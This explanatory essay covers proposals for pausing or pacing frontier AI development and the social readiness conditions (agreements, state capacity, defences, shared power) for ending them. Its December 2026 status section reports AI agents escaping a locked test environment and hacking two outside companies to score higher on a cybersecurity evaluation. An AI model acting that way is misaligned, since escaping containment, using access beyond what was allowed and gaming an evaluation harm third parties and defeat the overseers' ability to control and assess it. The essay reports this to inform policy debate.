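# Should society have to be ready before AI scaling resumes? Agreements, state capacity, defences and shared power as conditions for ending a hold

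## What is a hold on AI capability, and what would end it?

A capability hold is a period in which companies or governments deliberately keep frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, from becoming more capable. Existing models stay in use. The usual reason for proposing a hold is to give safety research time to catch up. Developers have no reliable method of alignment, which means making an AI system dependably pursue what its developers and users intend, yet some of them are openly trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some proposals would end the hold when researchers have solved the technical problems, while others would also require society to be ready, with agreements between states, governments able to oversee stronger systems, defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, and institutions that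 keep power shared.

### How models become more capable

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly as it processes enormous amounts of data. Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power ("compute"), more or better data, or better algorithms, and usually all three.

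The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides an AI company's compute into three uses. Some of it serves customers, which the industry calls inference. Some goes to capability research, meaning the training of stronger models, and some to safety research. All of it comes from the same chips, so whatever one use takes, the others lose. In the scenario Gan works with, a company at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. The pace of progress is then

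dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where F is the capability of the best model, K is total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is one half in Gan's numbers, so quadrupling the research compute only doubles the pace. The term φ(F) stands for how productive the research is, and it rises with F because better models help to build the next ones. Gan's scale runs from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the whole climb takes 18 months, and the second half of it takes about three. These are assumptions in an illustrative scenario and not a forecast. Still, if AI speeds up AI research in anything like this way, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have very little time left in which to act.

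### What a hold would fix in place

Compute is the easiest thing to limit because inspectors can count it. A compute cap is a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train or develop a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants superintelligence postponed, possibly for decades. Their cap applies to the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. The agreement would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

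Developers already train models with more compute than that limit would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using it and other current models, and inspectors would check that large groups of chips were running those models and not training new ones.

A capability ceiling limits what models can do, regardless of how much compute went into them. The best-known example is Plan A, the path recommended in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China pause development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart five years later. A ceiling is closer to what people fear than a FLOP count is, but someone has to measure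 capability, and the companies being measured have a financial interest in the result. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers a compute cap for roughly this reason, because compute is a proxy that is easier to verify.

The simplest hold is a halt to new training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government could order companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Existing models would keep answering questions and writing code but would not improve. Lifland and colleagues, who also belong to the AI Futures Project, treat this as a stopgap until better rules are available. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Plan A opens with such a halt before training resumes under shared rules.

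None of these holds freezes everything. Under a compute cap, capability still rises because researchers find better algorithms and data, which let them get more from the same number of operations. Finke says a cap would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the compute that companies commonly use. To close this gap, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Plan A instead stops progress in software while the world goes on building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, the same research would run on vastly more hardware. The choice of which input to fix therefore matters a great deal, because even a hold that looks complete may lead to a later jump in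 capability.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. The AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car. Lifland and colleagues also count a temporary pause as pacing, but their other options fit the narrower meaning. One could require companies to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models stronger. Another could let them use a model for AI research only after it has been finished for some months, perhaps nine. The most ambitious would limit risk itself, for instance to less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues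 think this would be the best regime if regulators could run it well, but they are not sure that regulators could.

### Why hold at this point

People have been proposing pauses since at least 2023. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thinks the early proposals made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says his objection was always about how the extra time would be used. Models in 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone, so he compares studying them for alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment work with them could greatly reduce the risk.

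Researchers can use current models to do safety work as well as study them. These models already grade other models' outputs during training, monitor models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, and help to label the internal parts of neural networks. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is strong enough to improve safety work radically but, given the precautions in place, cannot disempower humanity. If society can sustain only limited restraint, it should use it at this stage. Stopping earlier would give researchers time but weaker AI help, while stopping later would mean relying on systems that could take over to carry out the safety research.

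Gan has a formula for the risk side of this. The chance of catastrophe in a given month, if none has happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having models of capability F in use, S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the second term is the danger of moving on to stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. During a hold, dF/dt is zero, so the second danger vanishes. The first remains but shrinks as S grows. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

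The last step of the formula relies on the assumption that what researchers learn from present models will protect people from later ones. If those lessons do not carry over, a hold does little more than postpone the danger.

Carlsmith is not certain that the sweet spot exists, or that anyone could stay in it for long, and he grants that a strategy of moving as fast as possible and promising to stop at the last moment deserves some suspicion. Earlier slowdowns might also make later ones easier, since governments and companies would have had practice. MIRI's leaders, as he understands them, reject the premise because they expect AI labour to be either unhelpful or unsafe until humans, possibly with technologically enhanced minds, have made radical progress on alignment. On that view, a hold should start sooner and last much longer, giving society far more time to change.

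### Conditions for ending it

A technical exit criterion concerns the AI systems themselves. Finke's examples include building a model above a set level of capability whose outputs researchers can explain through a complete list of "features", the distinct concepts that the model computes with. A readiness condition concerns society's agreements, governments, defences or distribution of power. In an example from Finke, each state in the agreement would submit a report, in a fixed format, on how it would handle rapid job losses at home and how it would act abroad once advanced AI arrived.

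The report would be far easier to produce than the fully explained model, which is a weakness because a government can file an excellent plan and still lack the state capacity (staff, skills, legal powers and equipment) to carry it out. Finke groups alignment research and social resilience together as "preparedness", without separating the two kinds of condition, and does not think any of the examples would be sufficient alone.

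A separate distinction is between loosening a hold and ending it. A hold that caps compute can end gradually, with the cap going up once the parties meet some condition. Finke calls this a relaxation condition, because it loosens the limits by one step. A termination condition is a relaxation condition that ends the hold altogether. The line can blur in practice, since a cap raised high enough no longer restrains anybody. But ending a hold requires stronger evidence of readiness than loosening it. Suppose governments agreed to raise a cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP once hospitals and power grids had passed a test of their cyber defences. They would need to know only that society could cope with somewhat stronger models. To end the hold on the same evidence, they would need to believe it could cope with anything that came afterwards.

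### Where things stand in December 2026

No general hold exists. What does exist is a campaign for the ability to impose one, and some voluntary steps by individual companies.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later made a loose readiness argument, saying that the world may have to pace AI to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

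A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). It had 1,224 signatories at first and 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it. By one early count, they made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, and they included chief scientists and company founders. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They do not ask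 anyone to slow down yet. They want the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they do not say how to tell when enough time has passed.

Amodei signed the letter and went further in a September essay. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents had shown what a misaligned swarm might do if it were more capable. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, above all China. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

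*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The last would involve "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is in effect a hold with a technical exit criterion, applied to one model at a time. Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build AI safely.

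He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and customers keep the models they have. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that Anthropic would wait longer if it had to.

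Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he suspects is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Lifland expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. If that measure lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, he estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests putting a wait of 60 to 90 days into law, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work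 by three and a half to five months.

These are all medians of very wide distributions, and they come from a group that wants a pause. Amodei's stated purpose for the six weeks was also not to postpone dangerous capabilities, and the time could still allow for better security and a better-aligned model. But if Lifland is even roughly right, the delay gives everyone else almost no extra time. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and the United States to use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

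## Who has proposed conditions beyond technical safety, and what do they say?

People usually give broader reasons for slowing AI down than the conditions they set for speeding it up again. In his September essay, for example, Amodei warned about cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as well as loss of control, and he wanted to slow capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". But under the pacing principle he published in November, a company could go ahead with a stronger model once safety and security had improved to match, even if nothing had changed in the job market or public health. Several other proposals do include conditions beyond safety and security, though few are firm and hardly any are precise.

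### A ban until scientists agree and the public consents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, published a one-sentence statement in October 2025 (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed, including researchers and public figures.

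Both conditions are strict requirements. In its better-known letter of March 2023, the institute asked for a pause of at least six months. The 2025 statement specifies no length for the ban, and meeting the conditions would not oblige any government to lift it.

Scientific consensus is close to a technical exit criterion, because the scientists would be judging whether people can build and control the system. But the test is what scientists believe, and the wording leaves open which scientists count and how many must agree. The people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. Counting them would give those companies a say in when the ban ends, but excluding them would discard much of the expertise.

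Public buy-in is an unusual readiness condition because it concerns whether people consent, not whether society could cope. A public excited about new medicines might agree to superintelligence while its power grid was highly vulnerable to attack. The statement also does not specify whose public must agree, or whether a poll would be enough or a vote would be needed. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent agreement with the statement and 5 percent support for the status quo. If 64 percent is strong support for the ban, 64 percent in favour of building might also count as strong, though nobody has committed to that.

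The preamble lists economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and civil liberties, and risks to national security, none of which has a condition of its own. On a more charitable reading, buy-in may be meant to cover them all, since people who fear for their jobs or liberties will presumably withhold their support until somebody has dealt with the problem. That would make buy-in a flexible condition, but it works only if the public can also judge the less visible dangers.

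The ban is also narrower than a capability hold because it covers only superintelligence. Companies could keep scaling below that level, and they might not know they had reached it until after training the model.

### A treaty with a list of possible exit terms

Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as one way to put the statement's prohibition into practice. Its only general rule for ending is that it is meant to last until the conditions surrounding AI development are "no longer catastrophically dangerous". That rule is hard to disagree with, but it gives very little guidance on when the treaty should end.

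Scher and colleagues go on to suggest what might satisfy it. Alignment researchers would have a years-long record of solving problems in their field. There would be an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, along with strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Any further development would take place in a project under global monitoring. They introduce all these conditions, including those on alignment, with the words "may include", and say the details remain open to debate.

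The social conditions are even weaker. World leaders "may also wish to stipulate" that unemployment, concentrated power, geopolitical instability and misuse be solved or at least mitigated first. Misuse appears in both lists, which suggests that nobody meant them as legal text.

The globally monitored project would be the easiest of these terms to check, because inspectors could see whether it existed and who had access. The other terms need a numerical threshold or someone to judge whether they have been met. A "years-long" record might mean three years or thirty, and controls on misuse that are strong enough for today's models may be far too weak for the models a relaxed treaty would allow.

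The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose does not require the public buy-in that the 2025 statement calls for. An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its initial members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues keep the council small on purpose, since the treaty is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. They expect other powerful states to join as appropriate, but two governments could probably still decide, without public consent, that the world was ready.

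Earlier writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the treaty's drafters work, helps explain why the social terms are optional. Barnett and Scher, two of the four drafters, argued in 2025 for a halt to prevent superintelligence from arriving before people are ready. The treaty paper cites them for the point that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, and adds that people who do not worry about misalignment might support one for those reasons. It therefore treats help with social problems mainly as an extra benefit that can attract supporters, and the decision to resume does not depend on solving those problems. Scher and colleagues still think that leaders will probably want at least years to deal with them, even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

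They have less hope for defences, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may remain cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. So their conditions focus on controlling who gets a dangerous capability, rather than on vaccines or hardened computer networks, which limit the damage once somebody has it.

The halt might also end with none of the conditions met, if leaders chose to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of doing so against the risk of a secret project somewhere.

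### Plan A and slow joint scaling

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, would let AI advance under supervision for most of the period. Plan A presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but it would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Countries declare where their AI chips are, and all new training stops while the two sides negotiate longer-term rules. Training then resumes under what the plan calls total research transparency. Companies publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used at their frontier training centres, but the data centres that serve customers stay private. Companies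 also keep the model weights closed, partly because terrorists could otherwise download a model and remove its safeguards.

Publishing the research removes much of the advantage of racing. In the scenario, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the AI Futures Project wants them to move slowly towards superintelligence together. The deal is also backed by a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, each exposed to the rival's army. If the deal collapsed, each side would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could seize them.

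An agreement is therefore the condition for restarting. Governments need to know where the chips are, be able to check how companies use them, and be able to read the research. After that, each step up depends a good deal on mutual consent. If one government objects to what a company in another country is doing, the governments discuss it and may agree to ban it. This rule can respond to surprises that no list of conditions would have anticipated. But it also lets whoever is in office decide what to object to, and a government whose companies are doing well may object only weakly.

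The parties pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI is at the level of top human experts. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, add that nations also limit economic growth to one doubling a year by trading a capped supply of compute. People hand control to the AIs only once they are certain that the AIs are fully aligned. This last condition is a technical exit criterion, as strict as any in these proposals.

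Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) lists the problems that the slowdown is supposed to ease: losing control of AI, governments lacking time to make policy, concentrated power and massive job loss. The plan's measures for these include a dividend for citizens and substantial defences against biological weapons. In the scenario, these measures accompany scaling as parts of a larger package. A readiness condition would go further, for instance by holding models at their current level until the dividend had reached people or the biological defences had passed a test.

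The AI Futures Project also considers a complete pause, which it calls Plan S. In the best versions, the world would stop making frontier models more capable, take several years to think, and resume once it had planned a safe and broadly beneficial path. This amounts to a very loose readiness condition. The group finds Plan S attractive in some respects but thinks that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Plan S is the better choice if the deal is likely to last, but otherwise the time is better used for supervised progress. The risk of collapse also counts against long lists of conditions, because meeting them would use up time in which the deal still holds.

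Plan A's scenario puts the international deal before serious domestic rules, but Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that in reality it may be better to start with domestic regulation. The plan as written requires the deal, but some first steps towards the plan might not.

### A speed that depends on resilience

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI in the newsletter *Threading the Needle*, wants to avoid the stop that the treaty and Plan A begin with. He thinks halting AI and then restarting from a worse position would be a blunder. Under his version of pacing, AI development goes faster "if we're comfortable with security and resilience" and slows when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions.

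He gives three examples of how institutions get overwhelmed. Companies that defend computer networks might still be struggling with Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, when an equally capable open-weight model comes out. Their adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available, would then have run out. Congress might take longer to pass a bill than companies take to produce a new generation of models. Regulators who rely on quarterly reports could miss a great deal between reports.

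These examples suggest possible measurements, such as the time defenders need to repair the flaws a new model finds, but Leicht does not turn them into conditions. He also does not settle whose comfort matters, and an AI company, a hospital and a senator might become comfortable years apart. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice. He worries that politicians will soon want to slow AI anyway and, without a better option, will shut down one or two laboratories.

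He recommends preparing three tools and using them in sequence. Input limits would reduce the compute or other resources that go into AI development. Safety gates would stop further development until a model met a standard. Speed limits would cap how much progress could happen in a given period.

Only safety gates set conditions for progress, and those conditions concern the model. A speed limit gives defenders and legislators more time but does not depend on whether they use it. A country could keep to the limit for five years, neglect its cyber defences, and still be free to continue. Leicht sees an advantage in this, because slower progress may reduce the need for heavier rules, and even someone who opposes most safety regulation could support it. He wants to pace progress for the sake of resilience and uses resilience to judge how fast to go, but a lack of it, however severe, would not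 automatically stop the next model.

### A moratorium that ends when Congress passes a law

American legislators have produced the most detailed social conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, describing it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Sen. Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press did not expect the bill to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

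Sanders's text in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. That includes any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need. The moratorium would continue until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

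- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers benefit from the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected communities can approve or reject them.

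One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

All of these conditions are mandatory, but they only require Congress to pass laws, so the moratorium can end before anyone knows whether the laws work. For example, a new agency could have the legal power to approve AI products but no engineers able to examine them. The sponsors' press release describes a moratorium that lasts until strong safeguards "are in place", which most readers would take to mean more than a signed law.

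Congress would also be judging its own work, since the text names no outside body to decide whether a law ensures that workers benefit. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions would still have political force, because legislators would have to explain dropping them, but they would not bind anyone as a treaty between rival states might.

Some conditions are so strong that governments might never literally meet them. Policies that "prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence" could mean retraining and wage support, or that nobody loses a job to AI. The bill would have the Secretary of Energy publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water and energy use, noise, wages and the jobs it creates. Those figures would help test the local conditions. But the reports would not have to cover the jobs that AI displaces elsewhere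 in the economy or how the companies' wealth is distributed, so they would be of little use for testing the broadest promises.

The moratorium would also fall short of a full capability hold, because companies could keep training stronger models in their existing data centres. But if it ended badly, there would be less new hardware ready to use than under Plan A.

The bill has an international provision but does not depend on an agreement. From the day it became law, the United States would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would have such laws at first, and the United States would not have them yet either. The ban would put pressure on countries that need American chips, but much less on a country that makes its own.

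The bill's findings quote the 2025 superintelligence statement, but neither of the statement's conditions is among the bill's conditions for ending the hold. The bill requires buy-in only locally, by giving communities the right to turn down a data centre. The findings also quote Amodei, who thinks it "deeply unclear whether our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to wield the power that is coming. The bill tries to define that maturity, mostly in terms of workers and consumers. None of its conditions covers preparing for an engineered pandemic.

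### Which kinds of readiness come up

Some form of shared power is the most common demand, if public consent counts as shared power, but the form varies widely between proposals. International agreement is central to the two plans that have to restrain China as well as the United States. On state capacity, the proposals usually specify a power or a procedure, such as federal approval of AI products, and seldom require evidence that officials could use it well. The biggest gap is in defences. Biological and cyber attacks are among the most common reasons for slowing down, yet no proposal here makes a tested defence against either a firm condition for continuing. Finke's example conditions, which include national plans for job losses, are closer to something an official could check.

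In the table, a dash means that a proposal's main terms do not include a condition or measure of that kind.

| Proposal | Agreement | State capacity | Biological defence | Cyber defence | Shared power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement (Future of Life Institute) | – | – | – | – | Required, as "strong public buy-in" |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Treaty creates the halt; a globally monitored project is a suggested exit term | Only as far as misuse controls need it | Misuse controls suggested, not defences | Misuse controls suggested, not defences | Leaders may add it |
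| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Required before training resumes | Needed to verify the deal | Recommended alongside scaling | – | Pursued alongside scaling |
| Pacing by resilience (Leicht) | – | Guides the speed | Only as part of general resilience | Guides the speed | – |
| Data centre moratorium (U.S. Senate bill) | Not required; export ban on countries without similar laws | Law on federal product approval required | – | – | Laws on workers' gains, shared wealth and local consent required |

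## If alignment were solved, why wait for anything else?

Many people who expect superintelligence think the hard part would be over if researchers found a reliable method of alignment and every leading company adopted it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this as an "all or nothing" view, in which either AI systems escape human control and nothing else matters, or they do what people want and people use them to solve every other problem. If that were right, a technical exit criterion would be enough to end a hold.

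Supporters of readiness conditions argue that an aligned system does what someone wants, so people can still misuse it, or use it to seize power or disrupt society, sometimes with permanent harm. Institutions adapt more slowly than models improve, they argue, so institutions will not be ready in time unless scaling stays on hold.

### What alignment leaves unsolved

Alignment makes an AI system useful to whoever directs it, and some of those people will want to do harm. An aligned model could give a terrorist competent help with a pathogen, or help a government stay in power illegally. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and administrators who may abandon them, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would end that dependence. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, similarly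 fears that AI tax agents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents.

AI can disrupt society without anyone intending harm. If thousands of firms replace staff with AI, many people will be out of work, even if every system does exactly what its owner asked.

Developers could try to align their systems with something better than the user's wishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse want companies to settle in advance what an AI should do if, say, an American president gives it an order that may violate the Constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. That would probably prevent some abuses. But *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that some developers release models without safeguards, that thieves may steal a model's weights, and that small teams with the weights can cheaply remove its safeguards.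 Barak doubts that good character would be enough even in a well-guarded model. A model inside a classified facility gets very little information beyond what its users give it, so it may be unable to recognise a coup, and he expects pressure on developers to supply such facilities with models that refuse less.

People could still use aligned AI to do harm, but that is no reason to hold AI back if society can repair the damage, as it often can. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. Society cannot undo a pandemic, though, and a seizure of power may be just as final. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a group could entrench itself with AI of only intermediate capability, and any superintelligence that came later would then belong to that group. Mass unemployment falls in between. Governments can compensate people who lose their jobs, but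 Bernardi and colleagues warn that a large enough shock could lead to unrest that is harder to deal with than the early job losses.

Opportunities can also disappear for good. The United States and China could agree now that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of having all of it. If u(s) is the value of holding a share s, and holding nothing is worth nothing, then

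u(0.2) > 0.2 · u(1)

whenever each extra slice is worth less than the one before. Once one side has won, it has no reason left to sign. But the two sides also need compatible expectations. Suppose that value rises with the square root of the share, and that each government puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent. Each would then insist on at least 64 percent, and no division could satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse also admit that making such promises credible would be very hard.

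The claim that institutions are too slow rests partly on a thought experiment by MacAskill and Moorhouse, who imagine all the change between 1925 and 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also note that in 2020 the American drug regulator's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after its trial results were announced, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice.

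Institutions can sometimes move quickly, however. Barak contrasts the fast response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and worries that AI may resemble climate change, with dangers that build gradually and that politicians dispute. So he does not assume that the time would be used well during a pause. This is a serious problem for a fixed-length pause, because a government could do nothing until it ended. It is less of a problem for a readiness condition, which idle waiting would not satisfy, though the hold might then last a long time.

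So the argument supports waiting only where the harm would be permanent, stronger AI would make it much more likely, and somebody would use the time.

### Keeping capability within a safe range

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three abilities that matter for developing advanced AI safely:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
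- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith uses a simple model to explain how safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together. Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation helps the developer see where it ends, and restraint keeps the developer from going past that point.

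The model is about losing control of AI, but Carlsmith thinks it extends in principle to other risks that grow with capability. He also counts "hardening" the world against rogue AI as safety progress. On this account, better defences for the power grid can widen the safe range, as better-behaved models can. A readiness condition is then a rule against exceeding the range that society's present defences allow. Carlsmith adds a fourth, vaguer factor, "backdrop capacity", which is how strong and functional a civilisation is in general and would presumably include a competent civil service.

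Carlsmith has two worries about restraint that also apply to readiness conditions. The first is that a hold can itself concentrate power, especially if it puts all advanced development into a single project or relies on one dominant country to enforce it. He guesses that risks such as bioweapons and mass unemployment strengthen the case for restraint, but he is unsure whether some kinds of restraint would increase or reduce the concentration of power. The second is that people may demand something close to proof of safety before lifting a restraint, while the world's other dangers continue.

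### The time before everyone has it

Society would need to adapt even if nobody built a stronger model, because existing capabilities spread as they get cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues use these figures to explain why controlling models is not enough. They want more adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

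Their framework traces the path from a harmful use to its final effects and identifies places to interrupt it. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to its computers. The company can help *avoid* the attack by keeping staff contact details private, and the state can help by credibly threatening to punish it. The company can *defend* itself by training staff to spot such emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted beforehand among the real ones can *remedy* some of the harm, because a foreign buyer cannot rely on what the criminal sells.

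Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep adapting well, which means identifying new risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring whether they worked. This suggests that readiness conditions should include a test of how well a government handles an unfamiliar threat, as well as a checklist of finished defences.

How long society has to adapt depends on how quickly capabilities spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive, so only a few developers can do it, while any fixed capability rapidly gets cheaper. Toner compares the falling cost to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors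 had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that preventing the spread of even real nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner would rather make the most of the adaptation buffer. She counts it from when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it, until everyone has the capability. Better forecasting would therefore lengthen the buffer, and so would delaying widespread access, for instance by keeping new frontier models closed for a while.

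In December 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public ones. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is somewhat longer. A few months may be enough for defenders to repair a known flaw in a popular program, but they are very unlikely to be enough to rebuild the security of every hospital.

A hold on frontier models does not stop this clock. Developers outside the hold can keep catching up, partly because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every T months, a developer with a share s of the leader's compute reaches the leader's fixed level after

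t = T · log₂(1/s)

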